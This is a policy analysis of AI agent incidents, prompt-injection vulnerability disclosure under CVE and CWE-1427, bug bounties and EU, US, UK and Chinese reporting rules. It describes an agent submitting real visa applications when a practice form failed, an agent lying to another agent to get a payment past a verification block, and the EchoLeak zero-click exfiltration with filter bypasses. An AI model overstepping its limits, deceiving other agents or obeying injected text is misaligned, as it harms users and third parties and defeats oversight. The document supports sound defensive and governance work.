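Another Anthropic test shows that a control incident can occur without a successful break-in. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

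Attacks and misbehaviour can also combine. Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction for the procurement agent to pay a new bank account. The finance system blocks the payment because staff have not verified the account. The email does not mention verification, but the agent falsely tells a second agent, which maintains the list of verified accounts, that a member of staff has checked this one. The second agent adds the account to the list, and the payment goes through.

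The attacker instructed the agent to pay, but it is unclear whether the false statement counts as part of the attack. The main definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent to take the action, and nobody directed it to make that statement. The footnote, however, covers actions "resulting from" a prompt injection, and without the injection the agent would have had no reason to make the statement. The gym case favours treating the statement as undirected, because if Andrew's request did not cover every means of fulfilling it, the attacker's did not either. The operator then has two faults to repair. An outsider's text could reach the payment tool, and the agent worked around a refusal. If the operator recorded the whole event as an attack, it might repair only the first.

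### What logs can show

A record of tool calls shows what an agent did. To find out whether anyone told it to, investigators also need the text the model read, including web pages, messages from other agents and notes the agent saved weeks earlier.

Investigators who find a hidden instruction still have to establish that it caused the agent's behavior. They can run the agent many times with the suspicious text and many times without it. If the agent makes an unauthorized payment in 40 of 100 runs with the text and in none of 100 without it, the text was almost certainly the cause. If the figures are 40 and 38, the agent would probably have misbehaved anyway. This comparison depends on accurately reconstructing the original conditions, which is difficult once the developer has replaced the model or the web pages have changed.

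Finding no instruction in the log is weaker evidence than finding one, because an attacker may have planted a backdoor during training, and the phrase that triggers it may look innocent. The log could then be identical to that of an agent acting on its own, although the agencies would count the action as instructed.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model generates explanations in the same way as any other text, and they may not match the actual cause. Demir reports that the gym agent described the removal as a test of its capabilities, and 紫牛新闻 adds that it apologised and promised to leave other people's places alone.

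There may also be too much material for people to read. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told Congress in October that, because of the volume of data, developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests. The US practices warn against relying on AI monitors alone, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

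Investigators can therefore classify the simple cases from good logs. In mixed cases, the classification depends on how far an instruction extends, which is a matter of interpretation. Investigators could work around this by recording, for each action, which text contained the request for it and which limit it broke, before classifying the event as a whole.

### Guidance for test environments

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, covers tests of agents' cybersecurity abilities. Testers sometimes reduce or disable a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so a model under test can be more dangerous than the version customers receive. Similarly, the US practices particularly concern models that developers have not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards, as Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*.

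| Guidance | Aim | Main audience | Agents in everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, May 2026 | Reduce the security risks of building and operating agents | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Included |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, Oct 2026 | Prevent, prepare for and respond quickly to control incidents | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision | Practices "may also apply" |
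| ASD, Nov 2026 | Contain unexpected or unauthorised activity during tests | Senior leaders who authorise and govern the tests | Excluded |

All three documents are advisory. The US document lists ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting, and recommends that company executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. ASD also addresses its advice to senior leaders, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. By the time ASD published this advice, Australia had also learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal.

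People who use agents at home or in an ordinary office get less help from the two newer documents. After the gym case, ASD repeated the Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But booking a gym class was already a non-sensitive task, and the harm came from the method the agent chose. ASD also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users, which would have helped Andrew more. The agency told online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale. This leaves part of the work of preventing harm to businesses that may never have chosen to deal with agents.

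### The European Commission's enquiries

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. It has held enforcement powers under the AI Act since 2 August, and first used them to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

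Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

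Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during tests. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Much may therefore depend on whether the company was already selling the model it was testing. The real-world exception is also hard to apply, because an agent that breaks into a live platform has real effects even though its developer never planned a real-world test.

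The Commission may have a way around the exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question would then be whether the developer had met its duty to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful models. If the lawyers' broader reading is correct, the act would provide little protection when a developer knows least about what a new model can do.

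### Unfixable or immature

The agencies have not called uninstructed behaviour a permanent problem, whereas David C comes close to saying that of prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA write of "emerging methods" in a "fast-evolving area" and expect new technical solutions to change how organisations apply the practices they recommend. Agencies usually describe immature fields this way. NIST also plans to update its incident response guidelines and to clarify how developers, operators and users should divide responsibility. But the recommended US practices include designing security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so the agencies evidently don't expect better training to solve the problem soon.

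Arguably, some of the risk will always remain. The definition includes implicit limits because no operator can write down every unacceptable way to pursue a goal. Andrew would have had to forbid removing other customers before knowing that it was possible. An agent has to infer limits like these, and it will sometimes infer them wrongly. But this argument is weaker than David C's, which rests on how current models process text. A more capable model might infer its user's wishes better, as an experienced employee does, without any change to its architecture.

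Testing is also more informative when there is no attacker. If an agent breaks its limits in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day can expect an incident about every ten days and can check that estimate against its records. This rate is a poor guide to prompt injection, because attackers look for inputs that make an agent fail. The rate can mislead even without attackers, because an agent may be much more likely to break its limits when it can't complete a task the intended way, as when the practice visa form failed to load.

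Deterministic safeguards, such as a payment cap in the finance system, work whether an agent is following instructions hidden by a criminal or its own bad plan. An operator can therefore set a cap without first deciding whether either risk is permanent.

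## What counts as a vulnerability, and how it is disclosed

A researcher who discovers how to hijack a language model agent has to decide whom to tell. The software industry has an established process for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally ends when the maker releases a fix and a record appears in the CVE catalogue. Some prompt injection flaws fit this process well. Others have no complete fix, no obvious owner or no clear victim, and makers disagree about whether these are vulnerabilities.

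### From private report to public record

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. CISA and the NSA, together with agencies from Japan and the Netherlands, have issued guidance on running disclosure programmes, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

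Suppose a researcher finds that a program lets strangers read private files. The researcher sends the maker a description of the problem and a way to reproduce it, then keeps the flaw secret while the maker confirms it, works out which versions it affects and writes a fix. A numbering authority then assigns the flaw a CVE identifier. Hundreds of organisations are numbering authorities, including many software makers, which number the flaws in their own products. The maker usually gives the flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm that would cause. Once the CVE record is public, customers can check whether they have an affected version installed.

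The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type of flaw and link to a public source. A CNA that discloses a CVE identifier has 72 hours to publish the record.

Some prompt injection flaws go through this process without difficulty. One example is CVE-2024-3303, which appears in GCVE's vulnerability database entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list) from GitLab, a platform for software projects. The February 2025 record lists the affected versions and the first safe ones, such as 17.6.5, so an administrator can tell whether to update by checking the installed version.

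### What the process assumes

The GitLab record is useful because the flaw was a defect with clear limits, one maker was responsible for it, and a new version fixed it. Disclosure also depends on the maker being able to reproduce what the finder saw. A language model's general tendency to follow instructions in untrusted content meets few of these conditions.

The CVE Program counts two flaws as separate vulnerabilities if each can be fixed without fixing the other. A developer may block one wording of an injected instruction but miss others, so applying this rule strictly could create a new vulnerability for every email that words the instruction differently. The authorities that assign CVE identifiers avoid this by using a single identifier when they are unsure whether two issues can be fixed separately.

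A rule on shared technology is harder to apply. When products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions, and they all share one if there isn't. For language models, whether a secure way exists depends on the task. A customer service agent can use the action selector design, so a maker that lets the model use every tool freely has arguably made a separate mistake. An open-ended programming agent may have no secure design, which would suggest one identifier for the whole class. Authorities that can't tell whether a secure way exists should assign separate identifiers.

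Responsibility is often unclear too. An agent may combine one company's model, another's scaffolding and a third's email connector. The model's developer can say that the model behaved normally and the application should have limited it, while the application's maker can blame the model. The position paper *Position* (2024) lists ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved problems for AI.

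Reproducing the flaw takes more work because the same email may hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a maker that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36) and may close the report as mistaken. It would need 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. This difficulty need not block a report, since the CVE Program asks only for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. A finder can provide it by reporting how many attempts succeeded, on which model version and with which settings.

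The lack of a patch also need not prevent a flaw from receiving an identifier. Under the CVE rules, authorities should assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", and they already do so for products whose makers have stopped supporting them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine learning flaws often work only partly and are expensive or significantly reduce performance. Under the CVE rules, an authority may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability.

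The period of secrecy depends more on a fix. Finders stay quiet so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before customers can protect themselves. If no fix is coming, silence protects customers only from attackers who don't already know the technique, and prompt injection has been public knowledge for years. An agreed deadline therefore makes more sense than waiting until prompt injection is fixed. The deadline gives the maker time to close a particular leak, and then the finder can publish even though the model is still open to injection.

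### The weakness type for prompt injection

The CVE catalogue lists individual flaws in particular products. Its companion, CWE, lists the types of mistake that cause them, and CVE records refer to it. Prompt injection has had its own CWE entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, since November 2024, based on a submission by Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directions.

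The entry is a subtype of command injection, which also includes SQL injection, and some of its advice reflects this. MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitising user input as "High". In its example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the entry numbers. The program can stop this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits, because valid entry numbers have a fixed format. Emails have no fixed format, so the rating is far too optimistic for an assistant that reads them. It also conflicts with David C's warning that attackers can always reword an instruction.

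MITRE is more cautious about testing and recommends running each test several times and repeating it whenever the model changes. It also describes the consequences of the weakness as "entirely contextual". The same injection might produce an offensive sentence in one product and let an attacker run code in another.

CWE-1427 may not cover indirect prompt injection, the form that most worries the agencies. In a note to people who classify flaws, MITRE suggests that a different entry might be needed if a product built its prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in these attacks. Jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, might also have a different root cause.

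In August 2026 GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under the entry. The most recent was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before an agent runs commands on a computer. Version 0.8.0 fixed it. The true number of prompt injection flaws in the catalogue is probably higher, because an authority may file a flaw under its result, such as running unauthorised code. For a fuller count, researchers have to classify the records themselves. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes using a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself.

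### Three hard cases

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker could extract data by sending a single email, without logging in or needing the victim to click on anything. The attack combined several bypasses, including ones for Microsoft's detector of injected prompts and its controls on links.

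Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. By the time the record became public in June, Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

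EchoLeak shows that a product flaw can be fixable even when the underlying weakness is not. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft could stop the data from leaving without making the model immune to hidden instructions. The CVE record therefore covers a defect that Microsoft could repair, and customers cannot learn from its fixed status what other routes attackers may find.

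Suppose an assistant only summarises emails as plain text. It has no tools, can't access other messages, and can't display links or images. A stranger emails it an instruction to write like a pirate, and it does. The weakness is the same as in EchoLeak, but the CVE Program advises authorities not to call a behaviour a vulnerability if it has no security impact. In separate advice to AI researchers who report flaws, it also rules out identifiers for installations that lack "meaningful real-world security relevance".

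It is less clear whether there is a vulnerability if the email makes the assistant leave out a warning or invent a deadline. A false summary arguably damages the integrity of information, one of the three properties in the CVE definition, along with confidentiality and availability. The case is stronger for the recruiter's software that approves a candidate because of a hidden sentence in a CV, since the candidate has changed the outcome of a process that outsiders were not supposed to control. Authorities that remain unsure after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier. If the maker later lets the assistant send email, behaviour that did not count as a vulnerability may become one, even though the model has not changed.

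A jailbreak that yields forbidden text is the least likely of the three to get a CVE identifier, because the attacker is usually the user and the text exposes nobody else's data. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. The CVE Program also advises against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability.

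That last rule has an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", which could matter to companies that sell injection filters. If a product is sold mainly for a filter that fails as badly as most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested, a finder could argue that the filter itself is a vulnerability. The rules do not specify how often a defence must fail before the exception applies.

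| Case | Harm | What the maker can repair | CVE identifier | Fit with CWE-1427 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Loss of confidential data | The route by which data leaves the product | Yes | Partial, because the instructions came from a third party |
| Email changes the wording of a summary | None, unless the summary misleads someone | Little beyond the prompt and the display | Normally no | Good, though no vulnerability results |
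| Jailbreak produces forbidden text | Possible misuse, but no breach of a system | The safeguard that failed | Normally no | Poor |

Whether a flaw receives an identifier also depends on who makes the product. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak entirely on its servers, so a similar leak in an OpenAI service might never have received an identifier from OpenAI. The CVE Program forbids the authorities that assign identifiers from refusing one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and it has a tag for services that exist only online.

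A finder can challenge a maker's refusal to recognize a flaw as a vulnerability. The maker normally decides first, but if the flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If so, another authority assigns the identifier. If the flaw is still secret, a finder who disagrees with the maker must go through a dispute procedure.

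### What governments have asked for

The US government has mostly tried to fit AI flaws into existing procedures. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), published on 14 January, explains how companies can share information about AI threats with the agency and its industry partners. People can report vulnerabilities through CISA's usual web form, and the playbook links to the agency's usual disclosure process. CISA (2025) describes this information sharing as voluntary in its announcement.

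Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 went further, giving the secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities (Federal Register, 2025). This includes tracking and reporting incidents and sharing indicators of compromise, which are traces that help others recognise the same attack. The order exempts national security systems, although two of the three officials run departments or agencies that depend on them.

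The provision does not specify whether a model that obeys hidden text has a "software vulnerability", and it does not require the officials to publish what they changed. There appears to be no public account of how they met the deadline, so it is unclear whether a federal agency that discovers an injection flaw today would handle it differently from before. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 called on agencies to share information about AI vulnerabilities with companies, and on the Department of Homeland Security to advise companies on fixing them. The White House order of June 2026 provided for a clearinghouse to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate patch distribution. The clearinghouse will help with bugs like GitLab's, but much less with weaknesses that have no patch.

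The CVE Program has been developing more specific advice on when prompt injection and other AI flaws should receive identifiers, and its AI Working Group had drafted a playbook by October 2025. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. Board members wanted precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, which is the distinction that separates EchoLeak from the pirate summary.

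British officials began with safeguard bypasses, including jailbreaks, which the CVE Program leaves out. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by NCSC-UK and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The two bodies welcomed programmes that invite the public to find bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommend that developers define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and give each report a unique identifier so that others can track and reproduce it.

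They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* notes that developers need mature security and disclosure processes first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive. Some of the questions the two bodies left open have no close parallel in ordinary disclosure, such as how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a model will be used. A severity score for EchoLeak made sense because everyone knew what Copilot could read. A bypass of the underlying model might be trivial in a homework helper but critical in the procurement agent.

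### What makers pay for

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, show which flaws developers consider serious. Most large developers now distinguish between a prompt injection that causes harm and one that only changes what the model writes.

Google's bounty programme for AI products, which opened in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 before bonuses for attacks that make a product take a harmful action. An injected instruction that unlocks someone's front door would qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks and injections that only produce unwanted content, which Google asks users to report through the product itself. OpenAI opened a separate safety bounty in March 2026 for cases in which outside text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time.

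A threshold like this spares OpenAI's staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat, but it excludes attacks that matter. Someone who reported an email that hijacks an agent in 5% of cases would earn nothing, although an attacker could send that email to thousands of agents. A better rule might accept a lower success rate when the harm is serious and the finder has documented enough attempts.

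Some programmes pay specifically for jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats its safeguards across many requests for information about weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak can therefore earn its finder more than many vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier. The payment reflects how much harm the developer fears, not whether the flaw meets the definition of a vulnerability required for a CVE identifier.

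Bounties, however, are a poor substitute for public records. The maker chooses what to pay for and often controls what the finder may publish. A customer may never learn that a product had an injection flaw if the maker paid for the report and quietly changed its servers.

### Whether more identifiers would help

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in models. The identifiers are for discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas all models are open to certain kinds of attack, so an identifier that repeats this fact for one model gives its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. When a careless application allows SQL injection, the flaw belongs to the application, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during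 training, because users can identify and replace the specific compromised file.

Companies use scanners that compare their installed software with the affected versions listed in CVE records. If a record listed every version of every language model, the scanner would raise the same alert for every product that contained one, and no update would clear it. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alert, and might pay less attention to a later flaw like EchoLeak.

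The people who handle reports are also overloaded. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, some participants described volumes at least ten times higher than before, with many duplicates and polished reports of flaws that did not exist. The increase came mainly from people using AI to search for bugs in all kinds of software. Prompt injection has added very little to the catalogue. CWE-1427 has 19 records, while the catalogue gained more than 40,000 records of all kinds in 2025 alone.

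Advocates of more CVE identifiers point out that a missing record can mislead buyers. Suppose a company is choosing between two email assistants that have each leaked data through prompt injection. One maker published a critical CVE record, and the other fixed its servers and said nothing. The company's purchasing staff search the catalogue and find a vulnerability rated 9.3 for the first product and no entries for the second. They choose the second, so the maker that disclosed its flaw loses the sale. A record may also have legal consequences, since the EU's Cyber Resilience Act restricts the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

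Several speakers at the July forum also disputed that a longer catalogue is a worse one. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system whose growth partly reflects more organisations reporting what they find. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but does not set its priority for repair. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when people other than the maker need to act or assess their risk, as a company does when it gives an agent access to its mailbox.

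NVIDIA's argument is convincing for models but does not justify keeping flaws in products undisclosed. NVIDIA wants identifiers for flaws in the applications and frameworks around a model, which would include EchoLeak. The harder dispute is about hosted services, where makers can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Assigning identifiers to those flaws would add relatively few records, each about a specific leak or unauthorised action. Buyers could learn about the model's general susceptibility from system cards, which can report an attack success rate that a CVE record has no standard place for.

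Pressure to involve AI companies more closely is growing. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that CISA wants AI companies to play a bigger part in running the program. Their involvement could produce clearer rules, but it would also give them more say in which of their own flaws count as vulnerabilities.

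### Separate reports and protection for researchers

*Position* argues that adapting the existing process to AI security is "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw are evidence against such a broad claim, since both went through the process successfully. The argument is stronger for jailbreaks and for weaknesses that many models share, which the process was not designed to record.

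In March 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a separate, standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to every developer they might concern. The centre would especially help with prompt injection, because an email that hijacks one company's agent may also work on a competitor's. At present the finder has to contact each developer separately, and a developer that receives a report has little reason to warn the others.

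A "flaw" in this sense can include any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose. That covers the pirate summary, but it could also bring in millions of trivial complaints. A workable reporting form would need fields for the model and version, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and successes, and the worst result the finder observed. Developers could then sort reports by harm without first deciding whether each one was a vulnerability.

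People who find vulnerabilities also face personal risks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who discover jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to tell developers, even though developers can usually deal with a particular jailbreak they know about. Testing a safeguard often breaks a service's terms of use, so the developer may close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. The US Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, testing whether a model will produce forbidden text may not count as security research under that policy, and the policy does not prevent a company from suing.

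Longpre's group and others therefore want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. The promise would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since a researcher who loses access cannot check whether a fix works. Developers have a legitimate reason to limit the promise, because a criminal caught probing an agent could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to use test accounts, avoid other people's data and report promptly would make that claim harder to sustain.

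The CVE Program introduced a narrower protection in August 2026. A numbering authority must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A maker that accepts requests only from people who sign a confidentiality agreement loses its right to decide first, and the finder can go to another authority. The rule does not oblige anyone to answer reports outside the CVE definition. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that makers differ significantly in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities, and cites a case in which major providers were slow to respond to a report about a language system.

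## Duties to report flaws and incidents

Some laws require a maker to report flaws in its product, while others require an organisation to report incidents that disrupt its services. Neither kind fits agents well, because an agent can break into someone else's system without its own maker being attacked.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The table compares the main rules. It describes the British bill as the government introduced it in November 2025.

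| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of digital products | National response team and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU NIS2 directive, Article 23 | Operators of essential and important services | National response team or regulator | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month |
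| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| US CIRCIA rule (pending) | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | Qualifying cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment |
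| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | MIIT | Any vulnerability in the maker's product | Two days |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, data centres, managed IT providers | Regulator and NCSC-UK | Incident with a significant impact, or capable of one | 24 hours, then 72 hours |

Not all of these duties apply yet. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA proposed a rule to implement it in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley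 points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the final text is not public, so companies don't know how much CISA has changed the rule's scope or the triggers for reporting.

The British duties will start only when ministers bring them into force by regulations. In the EU, lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, so Article 73 will apply to few systems until then.

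The rules differ more in what must be reported than in how quickly. Under NIS2, a hospital whose hijacked agent cancels hundreds of appointments must report the disruption even if no one knows the cause. The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's leak of a company's price list probably meets none of these conditions. Developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models accept a wider duty, which includes reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model within five days.

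China's rules have the earliest trigger. A maker must report a vulnerability to the MIIT within two days (often quoted as 48 hours) of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. Every company that sells an agent already knows about prompt injection, so on a literal reading they should all have filed reports as soon as their products went on sale. The rules also stop finders from publishing a vulnerability before the maker offers a remedy, unless the finder first consults the maker and the authorities assess the case. This ban could last indefinitely if no remedy comes, a problem that coordinated disclosure elsewhere avoids by setting a publication date.

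### What Article 14 asks of makers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, along with any remote processing that the maker provides and the product needs to work. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. That duty extends to products already on the market by then, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It reports once, through a platform run by ENISA. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* reporting page, the notification goes to the response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team passes it to its counterparts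 in the countries where the product is sold, but can delay doing so on security grounds. One reason for caution, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, is that the platform will hold a register of dangerous, unfixed flaws.

A customer's complaint or a media report starts the maker's time limit for reporting just as an internal investigation would, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The maker does not have to search its older products for past attacks, but the duty to report continues after it stops supporting a product. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

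A maker that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the act's article on fines applies only from December 2027.

### A hijacked email assistant

Suppose a French company sells an email assistant that customers install on their computers. At 10:00 on a Monday, the company receives a customer's logs, which show that a stranger's email made the assistant upload a confidential contract to an unknown website.

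Because customers install the assistant, it is a product under the act. If they used it only through a web browser, it would probably be a service outside the act, and the company might have to report under NIS2 instead.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Susceptibility to prompt injection easily fits this definition, even if a maker objects, as NVIDIA does about CVE identifiers, that a model open to injection is working as designed. A product can work as designed and still be susceptible to attack. The definition also does not require that a fix exists.

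The harder condition is active exploitation, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology. The customer's logs contain the stranger's email, so the condition is probably met. A researcher who demonstrated the same attack on a test account would not trigger the duty to report, because the act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing.

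If the logs contained no hidden instruction, the assistant might have uploaded the contract by its own mistake. With no malicious actor, there would be no actively exploited vulnerability. The company may have only a day to decide whether there was one, long before it could rerun the assistant enough times to establish the cause. If in doubt, it has good reason to send the early warning anyway, because under Article 17 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability.

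The early warning is therefore due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. The compliance company Sorena points out that neither deadline depends on a fix. But the final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and prompt injection has no known fix.

The company might argue that the 14 days never begin, because the vulnerability is the model's tendency to obey hidden text and no one can correct that. The Commission's page gives this argument some support, because it mentions only a "corrective measure". But the act itself and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* also include mitigating measures, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) counts the 14 days from when a patch or a workaround is available. Customers can prevent this particular leak at once by turning off the assistant's web access. If that counts as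 a mitigating measure, the 14 days begin almost immediately, even though the flaw itself can't be corrected.

This reading also has a weakness, because the act sets no minimum for how well a measure must work. Within an hour, the company could release a filter that blocks only the exact wording of the stranger's email. If the deadline runs from the filter's release, the company may close its report on a flaw that an attacker can still exploit by rewording the email.

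It makes more sense to treat the route by which the contract left the computer as the vulnerability, as Microsoft in effect did with EchoLeak. If the assistant's maker releases an update on Friday that stops the assistant from contacting any address the customer has not approved, the final report is due two weeks later. It can describe the leak and the repair, and warn that the model remains open to injection. Another email that tries the same route needs no new report, but an attack that succeeds through the assistant's calendar does. A maker that defined the vulnerability as prompt injection in general could report once and treat every later attack as already reported.

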